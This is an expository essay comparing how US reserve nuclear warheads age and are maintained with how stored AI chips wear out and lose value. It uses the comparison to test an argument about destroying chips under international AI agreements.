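# Aging of nuclear hedge stockpiles compared with obsolescence of stored AI chips

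## Reserve warheads, stored AI chips and the argument from obsolescence

A hedge stockpile consists of weapons or equipment that a state keeps out of use as insurance against a failure, cheating by a rival or a more dangerous world. The best-known example is nuclear. The United States has more warheads in storage than on missiles and at air bases, and it spends money to keep the stored ones usable as their parts decay. More recently, people who want international limits on artificial intelligence have raised a similar choice about AI chips, the processors on which companies train and run AI models. If governments agreed to hold back AI development, negotiators would have to decide what to do with the chips already in the world's data centers. The owners could destroy the chips, store them under monitoring, or keep them running on permitted work.

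Warheads in reserve become less useful mainly because their parts decay, while stored AI chips lose value mainly through obsolescence, as better chips become available. This difference suggests an argument about arms control. If a stored chip will soon be worth very little, states should give up chips more readily than they have given up warheads, and it becomes realistic to ask them to destroy their chips, which is simple to verify. Whether this argument is right depends on what each reserve could still do when its owner needed it.

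### What the United States holds in reserve

The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons*, a chapter of its handbook on the arsenal, uses "hedge" for warheads that the United States maintains to counter unforeseen events. A whole type of warhead or class of missile might fail, relations with another power might collapse, or a rival might improve its weapons and defenses faster than expected. Until 1991 the country could respond by building more warheads, because its production lines were running. It then stopped making new ones and has relied on spare warheads since.

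Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026*, the yearly survey that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* publishes as its Nuclear Notebook, estimate the size of each part of the arsenal as of February 2026:

| Category | What it covers | Estimated warheads |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed | About 400 on land-based missiles, 970 on submarine missiles, 300 at US bomber bases and 100 at air bases in Europe | 1,770 |
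| Reserve | In the military stockpile but in storage | 1,930 |
| Military stockpile | Deployed and reserve together | 3,700 |
| Retired | Intact, outside the stockpile, awaiting dismantlement | 1,342 |
| Total inventory | Stockpile and retired together | 5,042 |

These are good estimates. When the government last declassified the size of the stockpile, the figure for September 2023 was 3,748 warheads, only 40 more than the Notebook's estimate. US bombers do not normally carry nuclear weapons, but the Notebook counts the weapons at their bases as deployed because crews could load them quickly.

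A reserve warhead is one in the military stockpile that is not deployed on a missile or at a bomber base. Only some reserve warheads serve the hedge. Others are spares that bases use to replace warheads sent away for maintenance. Still others go to surveillance, the routine testing of sample warheads for defects and signs of aging by the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency responsible for the warheads. Technicians take a randomly chosen warhead off its missile, ship it to the Pantex Plant in Texas, take it apart and test the components. They may then reassemble it and return it to storage.

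The Defense Department also sorts warheads by condition. An active warhead has all its parts in place, including its limited-life components, which the department's *Glossary* defines as parts that degrade with age and need periodic replacement. NNSA's *The U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* gives gas transfer systems and neutron generators as examples. The gas is tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that boosts the yield of a warhead's first stage and has a half-life of about 12.3 years. An inactive warhead is a reserve warhead kept without its tritium and some other short-lived parts. Technicians remove the tritium as soon as practical and may not replace the other parts until ordered to reactivate the weapon, so it needs work before use.

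The hedge contains both active and inactive warheads. All of them must be available on timelines that US Strategic Command sets, and all receive the latest refurbishments. The Defense Department exempts another group of inactive warheads from life-extension programs, the refurbishments that replace or remake aging parts so that a warhead type can serve for decades more. It keeps this group as a backstop in case a refurbishment goes wrong. Officials check the safety of every inactive warhead but assess the reliability of only some. Reserve warheads therefore range from weapons that are ready to load to ones that nobody has updated in years.

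Retired warheads have left the stockpile but remain intact for a long time. The United States dismantled an average of more than 1,000 a year in the 1990s, but only 69 in 2023. At that pace, dismantling the warheads now in the queue would take about 19 years. Dismantlement also leaves the plutonium core, the hardest part to make, intact. In *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, since updated with 2026 figures, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) estimate that about 20,000 cores from dismantled warheads are in storage at Pantex.

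New START, the treaty that capped deployed US and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 with no successor, so each country can now load stored warheads onto missiles that have room for them. Shortly before the expiry, Knox (2026), in *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits*, estimated that the two countries could field hundreds more weapons within weeks and double their deployed forces within a few years. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia's reserve holds about 2,604 warheads, of which about 810 are strategic. China also keeps the vast majority of its estimated 620 warheads in storage, but those are its main force rather than a hedge.

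### What the main proposals would do with AI chips

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built to train and run AI models. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers until the model performs well. Using the finished model, for example to answer a user's question, is called inference. A training run usually takes far more computation than answering a question. Because chips differ so much in speed, analysts count them in H100-equivalents, after Nvidia's H100, which performs about 989 trillion operations per second in a standard 16-bit number format. A mixed stock with the computing power of 1,000 H100s counts as 1,000 H100-equivalents.

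A detailed plan for these chips comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. Its researchers believe that artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at every mental task, would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress toward such systems, possibly for decades. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴.

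The draft would leave most chips in existence. Within 120 days of its entry into force, each member would have to place every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared facility open to inspection and hand over a register of the chips. Large data centers could stay in place under private ownership. Smaller clusters might have to move into bigger sites, where their owners would use them remotely. The threshold is based on how long a cluster would take to perform a given number of operations. Running at half their peak 8-bit speed, 16 H100s would reach 10²² operations in 7.3 days but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. A site with 100,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ in under three hours, so the other members would want to know where such sites are and what they are being used for.

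Inspectors would then monitor how the chips are used, with cameras, power measurements and reruns of declared jobs. One simple technique is to join the chips with slow cables. Training with current methods needs much faster connections than inference does, so a slowly connected cluster can serve an existing model but cannot easily train a new one. If the coalition's technical body judged that no available method gave enough assurance, the owner would have to put the chips in monitored storage, which means keeping them powered off in a declared place where inspectors can keep checking that they stay unused. Scher and colleagues expect that some chips might need this until better monitoring technology matures.

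Destruction is a smaller part of the draft. Members would have to treat broken and surplus chips as working ones until the technical body had certified their destruction, and they could not destroy chips without oversight. A member found in violation might have to give up hardware. As a last resort, other states could use cyberattacks or military force to disable or destroy hardware used to pursue superintelligence.

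*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion text on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has nearly the same rules. Its commentary says more bluntly that centralizing the chips makes them easier to destroy if a party persists in violating the treaty. Scher and colleagues write "disable" instead of "destroy".

Unlike New START, the MIRI agreement also restricts what a departing state can keep. The state must give twelve months' notice and, during that time, either transfer its large clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment to places outside its territory that the coalition's leading members approve, or make them permanently inoperable. When New START ended, both countries kept their reserve warheads, which they are now free to deploy. Under the MIRI draft, the lawful value of a switched-off chip to its owner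 is the chance that inspectors will one day let it run again. The chip also has value as insurance, but only if the whole agreement collapses or the owner attempts a breakout, which means leaving or breaking an agreement and quickly using retained equipment to gain what the agreement forbade.

Scher and colleagues deliberately accept some breakout risk. Destroying the chips would lengthen the reconstitution time, which is the time a state would need to rebuild a capability after giving up the stored equipment, and rebuilding would be hard to hide. They estimate that if the world gave up both its chips and the industry that makes them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild the necessary infrastructure. But the world would also lose the services that existing AI models could go on providing. Since they think it feasible to track chips and verify their use, they doubt that the longer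 warning is worth switching everything off. They would also restrict research because of algorithmic progress, the improvement in AI methods that lowers the computation needed to reach a given capability. They cite a historical rate of about threefold a year, at which a fixed stock of chips could train steadily more capable models.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that some deals between the United States and China to slow AI would be easy to verify, although people often object that verification would be too hard. In his example, each country destroys a fraction of its chips once AI reaches some level of capability. Inspectors need to verify a chip's destruction only once, whereas they would have to keep monitoring a working chip because its owner can change what it runs at any time. Greenblatt concedes that a well-run comprehensive agreement would probably be better, because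 it would leave the chips available for safety research and ordinary business.

If both countries destroy the same fraction of their chips, both slow down and the leader keeps its relative lead in hardware. Suppose one country has ten million H100-equivalents, the other has two million, and each destroys half. The first still has five times as much computing power as the second, but both have less than before. For this to work, each side must know roughly how many chips the other started with, which critics of the proposal think is harder than it sounds.

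### The argument in four premises

The argument from obsolescence would help any plan that involves destroying chips, whether a fraction of them or all. It has four premises:

1. A state can keep a warhead reserve usable for decades, at a price.
2. Stored AI chips lose their usefulness within a few years.
3. A reserve is worth only what it could do when needed, compared with doing without it.
4. Parties readily give up what will soon be worthless.

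The conclusion is that destroying chips should be easier for states to accept than destroying warheads.

Premise 1 is based on the history of the US stockpile. The handbook chapter gives the warheads in the current stockpile an original design life of 20 years, and all of them date from the 1970s and 1980s. The W76, a submarine warhead, entered the stockpile in 1978, and the first refurbished one returned to it in 2008. The Department of Defense tentatively plans to replace the W76 in about 2045 to 2047, when its nuclear components would be some 65 to 70 years old.

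The second premise fits the way people in the industry talk about their equipment, and the MIRI draft already relies on something like it. Scher and colleagues would presume approval for sales of chips between members, but not for sales of the machines that make chips, because a chip's life is "typically only a few years" while a factory could supply new chips for many years. The argument from obsolescence extends this reasoning from selling chips to destroying them, on the grounds that destroying a chip that matters for only a few years should be a small sacrifice.

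Under premise 3, a reserve's value as insurance is the difference between what its owner can do when calling on it and what the same owner could have done at that moment without ever having kept it. If a government has 100,000 H100-equivalents in storage when an agreement breaks down, and it could buy ten times that much computing power within a month, the stored chips give it little more than a month's head start. If nobody will sell it chips, the stored ones may be all it has. For US warheads, the comparison has strongly favored keeping the reserve since 1991, because the country could not replace the weapons once they were dismantled.

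The first three premises imply that the warhead reserve remains worth something year after year, while the worth of the chip reserve falls toward zero. This inference is valid only if "usefulness" in premise 2 means the same thing as worth in premise 3, and it might not. An H100 that still works in 2035 will perform as many operations per second as it does today. Its resale price and the capabilities of other people's chips will have changed, but neither determines what its owner could do with it in an emergency.

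Premise 4 is the political claim that a party that expects to lose little by making a concession should not resist it for long. This must be true of the governments that sign, and also of the companies that own most of the chips and would be giving up working equipment. Even then, the conclusion is only that a government would refuse less firmly to destroy its chips than to destroy its reserve warheads, given the same rival. It might still refuse to destroy any chips.

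## How warheads age in storage

The parts of a warhead age at very different speeds. About 5% of its tritium decays each year, its explosives and plastics change over decades, and its plutonium core may last a century or more. Thousands of parts must work within microseconds of one another, so one expired part can make the rest useless.

*Preserving the Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Under a Comprehensive Test Ban* (Mosher 1997), a paper for the Congressional Budget Office, describes how most US warheads detonate in two stages. In the first stage, called the primary, chemical explosives crush a hollow plutonium shell, called the pit, until a chain reaction starts. X-rays from the primary then compress and ignite the second stage, called the secondary, which supplies most of the weapon's power. If the primary is too weak, the secondary does not ignite.

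### Tritium

Tritium makes a small primary strong enough to ignite the secondary. As the pit implodes, a mixture of tritium and deuterium, another form of hydrogen, enters its hollow center. Heat from the first fission reactions makes the two gases fuse, which releases fast neutrons that split many more plutonium atoms before the pit blows apart. This process, called boosting, let designers use less plutonium and build warheads light enough for one missile to carry several. All current US warheads rely on boosting, so they all need tritium, which steadily decays.

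The amount left after t years is

N = N₀ × 2^(−t/12.3)

where N₀ is the amount at the start and 12.3 years is the half-life.

| Years since filling | Tritium left | Tritium lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.5% | 5.5% |
| 5 | 75% | 25% |
| 10 | 57% | 43% |
| 12.3 | 50% | 50% |
| 25 | 24% | 76% |

The lost tritium turns into helium-3, which absorbs neutrons and so hinders the reaction that the gas should help.

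A warhead can fail long before its tritium is gone, because the secondary ignites only if the primary's yield passes a threshold. *Making Smart Security Choices* (Gronlund, MacDonald and colleagues, 2013), a report for the Union of Concerned Scientists, describes the performance margin as the primary's yield at the lowest permitted tritium level divided by the yield needed to ignite the secondary. If this ratio falls below 1, the weapon produces only a fraction of its designed yield, even though the reservoir may still hold a good deal of tritium. Mosher estimates that a weapon meant to produce several hundred kilotons would produce less than one in such a failure.

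Technicians replace the whole reservoir, the metal bottle that holds the tritium, before the gas falls too low. Military crews do this in the field, usually every few years. Warheads on submarines are harder to reach, so their reservoirs may stay in place for a dozen years, until the submarine comes in for an overhaul.

Designers can lengthen the service interval by starting with more tritium. To have a given amount left after T years, a reservoir must begin with 2^(T/12.3) times that amount, which is about 1.2 times for a three-year interval and 2.3 times for a 15-year one. Moving from three years to 15 therefore roughly doubles the tritium in each warhead, as Gronlund and colleagues calculated when some officials suggested servicing every warhead on a 15-year schedule. NNSA was already planning larger tritium loads for future warheads at the time, partly to lengthen the intervals and partly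 to raise the margins.

Tritium is rare in nature, so the United States has to make it. Until 1988 it used dedicated reactors at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. After closing the last of them over safety concerns, it took tritium from the thousands of warheads it was retiring. This supply could only be temporary because the recovered gas was decaying too. In 1998 the Department of Energy chose to make tritium in the Tennessee Valley Authority's commercial power reactors.

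Workers at the authority's Watts Bar plant replace some of the boron rods that help control the reactor with rods that contain lithium. When a lithium atom absorbs a neutron, it produces tritium. The rods stay in the reactor for about 18 months, until it is refueled, and then go to a plant at Savannah River that extracts the tritium. According to NNSA, the same site also recovers and purifies the tritium in reservoirs that come back from the field. Replacing a reservoir therefore wastes little tritium beyond what has already decayed.

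Production has been less flexible in practice. Tritium leaked from the rods into the reactor's cooling water at four times the expected rate, so NNSA irradiated fewer rods than planned to stay within the limits on radioactive water. It used 240 rods in one cycle and 544 in the next, but its long-term requirement was about 1,500. NNSA is still working to increase the number per cycle.

A presidential directive of 1990 also required a reserve of tritium large enough to cover five years without production. Gronlund and colleagues derive its size from the equation

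R(1 − f)⁵ = W[1 − (1 − f)⁵]

in which R is the reserve, W is the tritium in the warheads and f is the 5.5 percent that decays each year. The right-hand side is what the warheads lose in five years. The left-hand side is what remains of the reserve by then, because it decays as well. R comes out at about a third of W. Gronlund and colleagues doubted that the country still needed so much. Five years was the time it would once have taken to restart a reactor at Savannah River, and commercial reactors can raise production sooner.

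Keeping some reserve warheads inactive, without tritium, reduces demand for the gas. In an example from the same paper, taking 1,000 weapons out of an active stockpile of 5,000 frees enough tritium to offset about five years of decay in the other 4,000. The inactive warheads then need no tritium while they remain in storage.

The saving means that a stored warhead takes longer to return to service. Someone must fill a reservoir, install it, replace any other expired parts, and move the warhead to its base. This might not take long for one warhead, but hundreds would need the same gas, technicians and transport. Assuming similar loads, a reserve equal to a third of the tritium in service could fill about a third as many warheads as are in service. Once that was used, any further reactivation would have to wait for new tritium, and each batch of rods needs 18 months in the reactor.

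### Other parts that expire

Neutron generators fire a burst of neutrons into the pit to start the chain reaction quickly. They contain a little tritium of their own, which is one reason they expire. NNSA replaces them with help from the armed services, as it does the reservoirs.

Warheads usually use thermal batteries, whose electrolyte is a solid salt that conducts electricity only after a small heat charge melts it. These batteries are almost inert in storage and can last for decades, but each works only once, so engineers cannot test the one a weapon will use. They test others from the same batch instead.

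The high explosives around the pit change more slowly. Plutonium gives off heat as it decays, and Mosher notes that this heat can change the nearby explosives chemically and physically. The explosives have to crush the pit evenly, so small changes in their density or shape can matter. The plastic binder that holds the explosive powder together also ages. Gronlund and colleagues expect life-extension programs to include new explosives for this reason.

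Warheads also contain polymer foams, seals, cushions and adhesives. These can harden or shrink over the years, and some release gases that corrode nearby metal. Weapon scientists worry more about the organic materials in the secondary than about the seals and cushions, because nobody can test a complete secondary without a nuclear explosion.

The radars, fuzes and firing circuits can also become unreliable with age, but laboratories can test them thoroughly, and designers can replace an old circuit with a different one and check that it works. Finding original parts may be harder, since a circuit from the 1980s may still work perfectly but have no spares. NNSA sometimes alters a warhead because a component has become obsolete, without changing the weapon's military capabilities.

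Before the 1990s, these slower changes mattered less because few weapons stayed in the stockpile for more than 20 years. Designers could assume that many parts would last as long as the weapon. Mosher reasons that every component now has a limited life because warheads are expected to serve indefinitely.

### Plutonium pits

Plutonium-239, the main isotope in a pit, has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so only about 0.3 percent of it decays in a century. This loss hardly matters, but scientists worry about the damage each decay does to the surrounding metal.

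A decaying plutonium atom emits a helium nucleus and becomes a uranium atom, which recoils and knocks thousands of neighboring atoms out of position. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, one of the two laboratories that design US nuclear warheads, reports in its 2012 article *Plutonium at 150 Years* that each atom in the metal is displaced once every ten years on average. About 90 percent of the displaced atoms return to a normal position within a fraction of a second, but the remaining damage and the helium accumulate.

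Researchers feared this could have several effects. Helium could form large bubbles and weaken the metal. Empty spaces in the crystal could make the metal swell suddenly once the damage passed some threshold, as happens to certain metals inside reactors. The plutonium might also change into a denser, more brittle crystal form. Pits contain a little gallium to prevent that change, which would alter the metal's volume by nearly 20 percent. Any of these effects could make the pit implode differently and leave the primary too weak.

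In 1997 the government started a large study at its two nuclear design laboratories, Livermore and Los Alamos. Researchers took samples from pits that were 15 to 44 years old. To study the effects of longer aging, they also made plutonium that aged faster by adding 7.5 percent plutonium-238, an isotope with a half-life of only 87 years. The mixture accumulates damage 16 times as fast as ordinary weapons plutonium. They stored it at a higher temperature so that the metal would also repair itself faster, which was necessary for the samples to resemble naturally aged plutonium.

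The Livermore team measured the length of samples to within 0.1 micrometers, weighed the liquid they displaced, and pulled others apart to find their strength. By 2006 the fast-aging samples had reached an equivalent age of 65 years without significant changes in density or strength. By 2012 the oldest had reached an equivalent age of 150 years. The measurements indicated that the metal expands by only about 0.25 percent in volume over a century. Helium bubbles stopped growing at one or two nanometers across, and the team found no sign of sudden swelling. The metal did become stronger and more brittle, though the strengthening slowed considerably after about 20 years.

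How a small change in the metal translates into a lifetime depends on the warhead. Hemley, Meiron and colleagues (2007), in *Pit Lifetime*, the public version of a 2006 review by JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the US government, explain the method that the laboratories used. They compared a primary's margin M, the amount by which its performance exceeds what the secondary needs, with the total uncertainty U in that performance. A pit reaches the end of its life when M has fallen to the level of U. If aging reduces the margin by a known amount S each year and the uncertainty stays constant, the lifetime is

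T = (M₀ − U₀) / S

where M₀ and U₀ are the values for a new pit.

Suppose a warhead type starts with a margin of 2 and an uncertainty of 1, in arbitrary units, and its margin falls by 0.01 a year. Its pits last 100 years. If a second type starts with a margin of 1.2 and has the same uncertainty and rate of aging, its pits last only 20 years. In practice scientists do not know the rate exactly, so the uncertainty grows over time and shortens the calculated life further. Hemley and colleagues concluded that for types with small margins the main task is to manage the original margins and uncertainties. Engineers can, for example, compensate for an aging pit without altering it by using a better boost gas mixture, which raises the yield of the primary.

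The laboratories also reexamined data from underground nuclear tests of pits of various ages, in which instruments had measured some critical quantities to within 1 to 3 percent. Hemley and colleagues found no evidence in these data of aging that would harm the current stockpile within a century or less. They judged that most types of primary had credible minimum lifetimes of more than 100 years, and that the others had clear remedies. The laboratories were more cautious. NNSA's *Studies Show Plutonium Degradation in U.S. Nuclear Weapons Will Not Affect Reliability* (2006) gives a minimum of at least 85 years for the majority of pits in most weapons, 25 to 40 years longer than earlier estimates. Both figures are ages up to which the reviewers had confidence in the pits, not forecasts of when the pits will fail.

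These results are limited because the strength tests stretched the metal slowly at room conditions, whereas an implosion deforms it very fast under enormous pressure. Hemley and colleagues thought it unclear how well the slow tests' results applied to a real weapon. The Government Accountability Office (2024), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Information on the National Nuclear Security Administration's Research Plan for Plutonium and Pit Aging* that naturally aged samples are available only up to 65 years old. It added that pits now in the stockpile are older than any that the United States evaluated in underground tests.

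JASON was more worried in its letter report of November 2019, which NNSA (2020) forwarded to Congress. It acknowledged that experiments over the previous decade had found age-related changes in plutonium. Calculations with the measured rates of change showed no impending problem, but JASON warned that the computer models might not be valid for such old pits. It criticized the laboratories for giving the research too little priority and urged the government to start making pits again as soon as possible. It expected some pits to be 80 years old by the time new ones replaced them, even in the best case.

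NNSA began a ten-year research plan in 2021. Better instruments have since made it possible to check the artificially aged samples against ordinary plutonium. A scientist at Los Alamos National Laboratory says one measurement, precise to about one part in 100 million, lets researchers watch plutonium-239 age over a few hours without adding anything to speed it up.

JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026), the newest assessment, finds that the plutonium in the stockpile "appears to be aging slowly" and that the problems observed so far do not call present weapons performance into question. JASON reviewed the first five years of the research plan, in which scientists directly compared new and old plutonium and found gradual changes in its properties. It expects updated assessments for every weapon type by fiscal year 2030, although construction of a machine for studying plutonium in implosions is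 late. The public summary does not repeat the 100-year figure or replace it.

Whether this justifies replacing old pits is still disputed. NNSA describes replacement as a proactive measure, since pit performance degrades over time. Liang (2026), in *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are 'Aging Slowly'*, notes that the new findings may complicate the agency's case for large-scale production. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Unredacted Congressional Study Undermines NNSA Rationale for Nuclear Core Production* cites them as support for the group's view that aging does not yet justify such production. JASON still wants the country to be able to make pits in case a problem appears. For a reserve already in storage, the evidence favors the view that replacement is not urgent, since a pit made in 1980 would not reach even the laboratories' 85-year minimum until 2065.

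### How surveillance finds defects

Most of the evidence about the condition of the US stockpile has always come from taking warheads apart. Of the 1,054 nuclear tests the United States conducted before it stopped explosive testing in 1992, only 17 were meant to confirm that weapons already deployed still worked. Gronlund and colleagues note that all 17 succeeded, but that a meaningful estimate of reliability would have required far more tests.

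From the mid-1980s until 2007, the government withdrew a sample of 11 warheads of each type every year, or 22 over two years. If 10 percent of a type had some defect, a sample of 22 had about a 90 percent chance (1 − 0.9²²) of including at least one defective warhead. If only 1 percent had the defect, the chance fell to about 20 percent.

Since 2007 NNSA has instead set the number of each type it tests according to what it needs to learn. By 2013 it was testing more than 11 refurbished W76s a year because the refurbishment had changed them significantly. It was testing perhaps four or five B61 bombs a year, and had only a few hundred active. Testing nine bombs over two years gives about a 61 percent chance of catching a defect present in a tenth of the bombs. Engineers can partly make up for the small sample by choosing tests aimed at known or suspected problems.

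At the Pantex Plant, technicians open the sampled warheads and look for corrosion, cracks and other visible changes. Under the older system, they prepared eight or nine of every 11 for laboratory tests and the rest for flight tests. In the laboratory, engineers operate the detonators, electronics and other parts under conditions like those of actual use. Each year they also took apart the nuclear section of one warhead of each type and destroyed its pit to examine the metal.

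For a flight test, workers replace the nuclear material with inert material and measuring instruments, and a crew drops the weapon from an aircraft or launches it on a missile. The test shows whether the arming and firing parts work together in flight, after shaking, heat and acceleration that a laboratory can only partly reproduce. NNSA calls these flights one of its most important sources of data for assessing the stockpile.

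When a test gives an unexpected result, the laboratories first check whether faulty test equipment or handling caused it. If the weapon itself seems to be at fault, they may open a significant finding investigation to work out the cause, estimate how many other warheads have the defect, and judge whether it affects safety, reliability or yield. Some findings require no action, while others lead to repairs, new limits on how the military may use the weapon, or a lower estimate of its reliability.

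The results feed into an annual assessment. The directors of the Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia laboratories (Sandia is responsible for most of the non-nuclear parts) each report on the weapons in their care and say whether resolving any problem requires an explosive test. The commander of US Strategic Command writes a separate assessment. The secretaries of energy and defense send the reports to the president, who passes them on to Congress.

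This system has often fallen behind schedule. In 2001 flight and laboratory tests were significantly late for five of the nine weapon types then in the arsenal, and by 2006 laboratory tests were late for seven. JASON warned in 2009 that surveillance was "becoming inadequate", and the laboratory directors repeatedly complained of too few tests. NNSA then received more money for the work, but its project to record the normal condition of 235 components and materials slipped from 2012 to 2018. That record was meant to make later changes easier to spot. When tests are late, officials know less about whether a warhead will work, although the delay itself does not make the warhead worse.

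Testing can also use up the reserve it is meant to check. The United States had made only about 400 W88 submarine warheads when its pit factory closed in 1989, and it deployed an estimated 384 of them. Each year technicians destroyed one pit in testing and replaced it with one of the few spares. By 2004 only one spare was left to replace that year's pit, and Los Alamos had to learn to make W88 pits so that testing could continue.

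Evidence on inactive warheads is more limited because officials assess the reliability of only some of them, and random sampling has concentrated on deployed weapons. A flaw in a shared design will still show up in active warheads of the same type, but it is harder to catch flaws that develop only in long storage or in old parts that refurbished warheads no longer contain.

### Warheads without a missile

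Warheads can also become obsolete, and during the Cold War they usually did. According to NNSA's *The Stockpile*, a web page from the 2000s, the United States replaced aging designs every 10 to 15 years and kept many weapons of many kinds in case one failed. Mosher writes that new types typically came in before the old ones reached the end of their service lives. Older warheads might be too heavy for a new missile or lack modern safety features. Physical decay became the main concern only after the country stopped designing replacements and the existing warheads had to last.

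A treaty can make a warhead obsolete, just as a better weapon can. The W84 was a warhead for a ground-launched cruise missile that the United States began to deploy in Europe in 1983. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers, but it let them remove and keep the warheads. The United States scrapped the cruise missiles and stored the W84s, which then had no missile to carry them. The W84s were among the newest warheads in the country and had an explosive unlikely to detonate in a fire or crash.

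The Pershing II, a ballistic missile that the INF Treaty also eliminated, carried a warhead based on the B61 bomb. The United States converted some of those warheads into aircraft bombs, but it did not find a new use for the W84. The W84 was a candidate for a new air-launched cruise missile in the 2010s, but officials chose the W80. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019, which ended the legal ban on the W84's old missile but did not bring the missile back. Even with fresh tritium and sound pits, a reserve of W84s would still have needed years of engineering before anyone could use it as intended.

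### What upkeep can preserve

Premise 1 of the argument from obsolescence, that a state can keep a warhead reserve usable for decades at a price, holds up well against this evidence. The parts that expire soonest are the easiest to replace, and the pit, which the United States has hardly been able to make since 1989, is among the slowest to age. According to NNSA, an average of about 28 years has passed since the warheads in the stockpile were made or refurbished, which is longer than most weapons stayed in the stockpile during the Cold War.

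The premise depends on that work continuing. A warhead left without maintenance for 25 years would have a quarter of its original tritium, an expired neutron generator and explosives of uncertain quality, though its pit would probably still be good. The closest examples in the US reserve are the inactive warheads that the Defense Department leaves out of its refurbishments. Their pits may be as sound as any others, but restoring the warheads could take far more than replacing the tritium.

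## How AI chips age and lose market value

An AI chip can become less useful because its parts wear out or because it becomes obsolete, either when its maker stops supporting it or when better chips make it a poor use of power and space. Switching a chip off stops most of the wear but doesn't prevent obsolescence, because Nvidia keeps dropping support for old models and selling better ones.

### Wear in running chips

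Nvidia's AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs). *Lifespan of AI Chips*, Kshirsagar's analysis for Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, cites the most pessimistic estimate of how fast they wear out, which comes from an unnamed architect at Google. The architect estimates that a GPU that is busy 60 to 70 percent of the time lasts one or two years, or three at most, because of heat and electrical stress.

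Published failure counts do not support this. In 2024 Meta described training the largest of its Llama 3 models on up to 16,384 H100s. Its paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, lists what stopped the job during 54 days. There were 419 unexpected interruptions, of which faulty GPUs caused 148 and faults in the GPUs' memory another 72. If each of those 220 faults had destroyed a chip, the yearly failure rate would have been

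(220 / 16,384) × (365 / 54) ≈ 9%

At that rate, about 75 percent of the chips would survive three years and 57 percent would survive six. Actual losses were probably lower, since a restart or minor repair clears many faults. The chips were also fairly new, and electronics tend to fail more often in their first months than in the following years, so the count cannot show how often old H100s will fail.

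Even a modest failure rate can disrupt a large training run, because thousands of chips work in step and one fault can stop them all. Eight H100s usually share a server, so at a 9 percent annual failure rate, more than half of the servers would need attention each year. Meta still kept its training run going more than 90 percent of the time because software handled nearly all the restarts.

Newer data come from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025), by Cui and colleagues, counted errors over two and a half years on Delta's 1,056 H100s and A100s (the A100, from 2020, is the H100's predecessor). Memory errors were 3.2 times as frequent on an H100 as on an A100, but the H100's other critical hardware was more reliable. The paper projected that a larger system would need about 5 percent extra machines to cover failures, a much smaller expense than replacing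 every chip after two years.

Hardware can develop faults as it ages. The Titan supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran for nearly seven years on 18,688 Nvidia GPUs. Its weak point was the small resistors on the circuit boards rather than the processors. Partway through those years, the resistors began to corrode and fail, and the operators had to replace thousands of boards.

### Wear in storage

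A chip that is switched off carries no current and stays at room temperature, so the processes that damage running chips slow down enormously. Engineers usually estimate the effect of temperature with the Arrhenius equation:

A = exp[(E / k) × (1/T₁ − 1/T₂)]

Here A is how many times faster a part ages at the hotter temperature T₂ than at the cooler T₁, with both in kelvins. E is the energy needed to start the damaging process, and k is Boltzmann's constant, 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts per kelvin. If E is 0.7 electronvolts, a common assumption for silicon, a chip at 75 °C ages about 50 times as fast as one at 25 °C.

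Manufacturers use the same equation to interpret storage tests. In a standard test from JEDEC, the industry's standards body, a manufacturer keeps unpowered chips in an oven, typically for 1,000 hours at 150 °C, and then checks that they work. Those 1,000 hours correspond to roughly 350 years at 25 °C if E is 0.7 electronvolts, but only about 11 years if E is 0.4. The result therefore depends heavily on which process the manufacturer assumes will cause the failure. The test also leaves out moisture, corrosion and everything on the board around the chip.

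JEDEC and the International Electrotechnical Commission both publish guidance on long-term storage, which the commission defines as more than 12 months. The usual methods are sealed bags with a drying agent, or cabinets filled with dry air or nitrogen, in a room kept at a steady temperature. Much of the guidance concerns chips not yet soldered to a board. If such a chip has absorbed water, the heat of soldering turns the water to steam, which can crack the package. An H100 in a server has already been soldered, so it no longer faces this risk, but moisture can still corrode its connectors and, if the air is polluted, parts like the resistors on Titan.

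Solder joints mostly break because metals and plastics expand by different amounts each time a chip heats and cools. A server stored at a steady temperature avoids these cycles. Tin surfaces can slowly grow metal whiskers, which sometimes cause short circuits. Manufacturers limit this growth through their choice of alloys and coatings.

Capacitors are a greater concern, particularly the aluminum electrolytic type common in power supplies. These contain a liquid or gel and a very thin oxide layer, which deteriorates without voltage. After several years in storage, applying full voltage can destroy the capacitor. Technicians can often restore the layer by raising the voltage slowly, or they can replace the power supply. The ceramic and solid polymer capacitors near the processor do not have this weakness.

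Cooling parts also need maintenance. Grease in fan bearings thickens, the paste between a chip and its heat sink can dry out, and rubber seals harden. Owners of liquid-cooled systems would probably drain them before storage, because standing coolant can corrode metal and grow bacteria. All these parts are replaceable and cheap compared with the chip, though a site with 100,000 chips has many of them.

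A stored cluster may lose its data before any of its hardware fails. JEDEC's standard for data-center solid-state drives requires a heavily used drive to hold its contents for only three months without power at 40 °C. An owner who expects to restart a cluster after ten years should keep the software somewhere other than on these drives.

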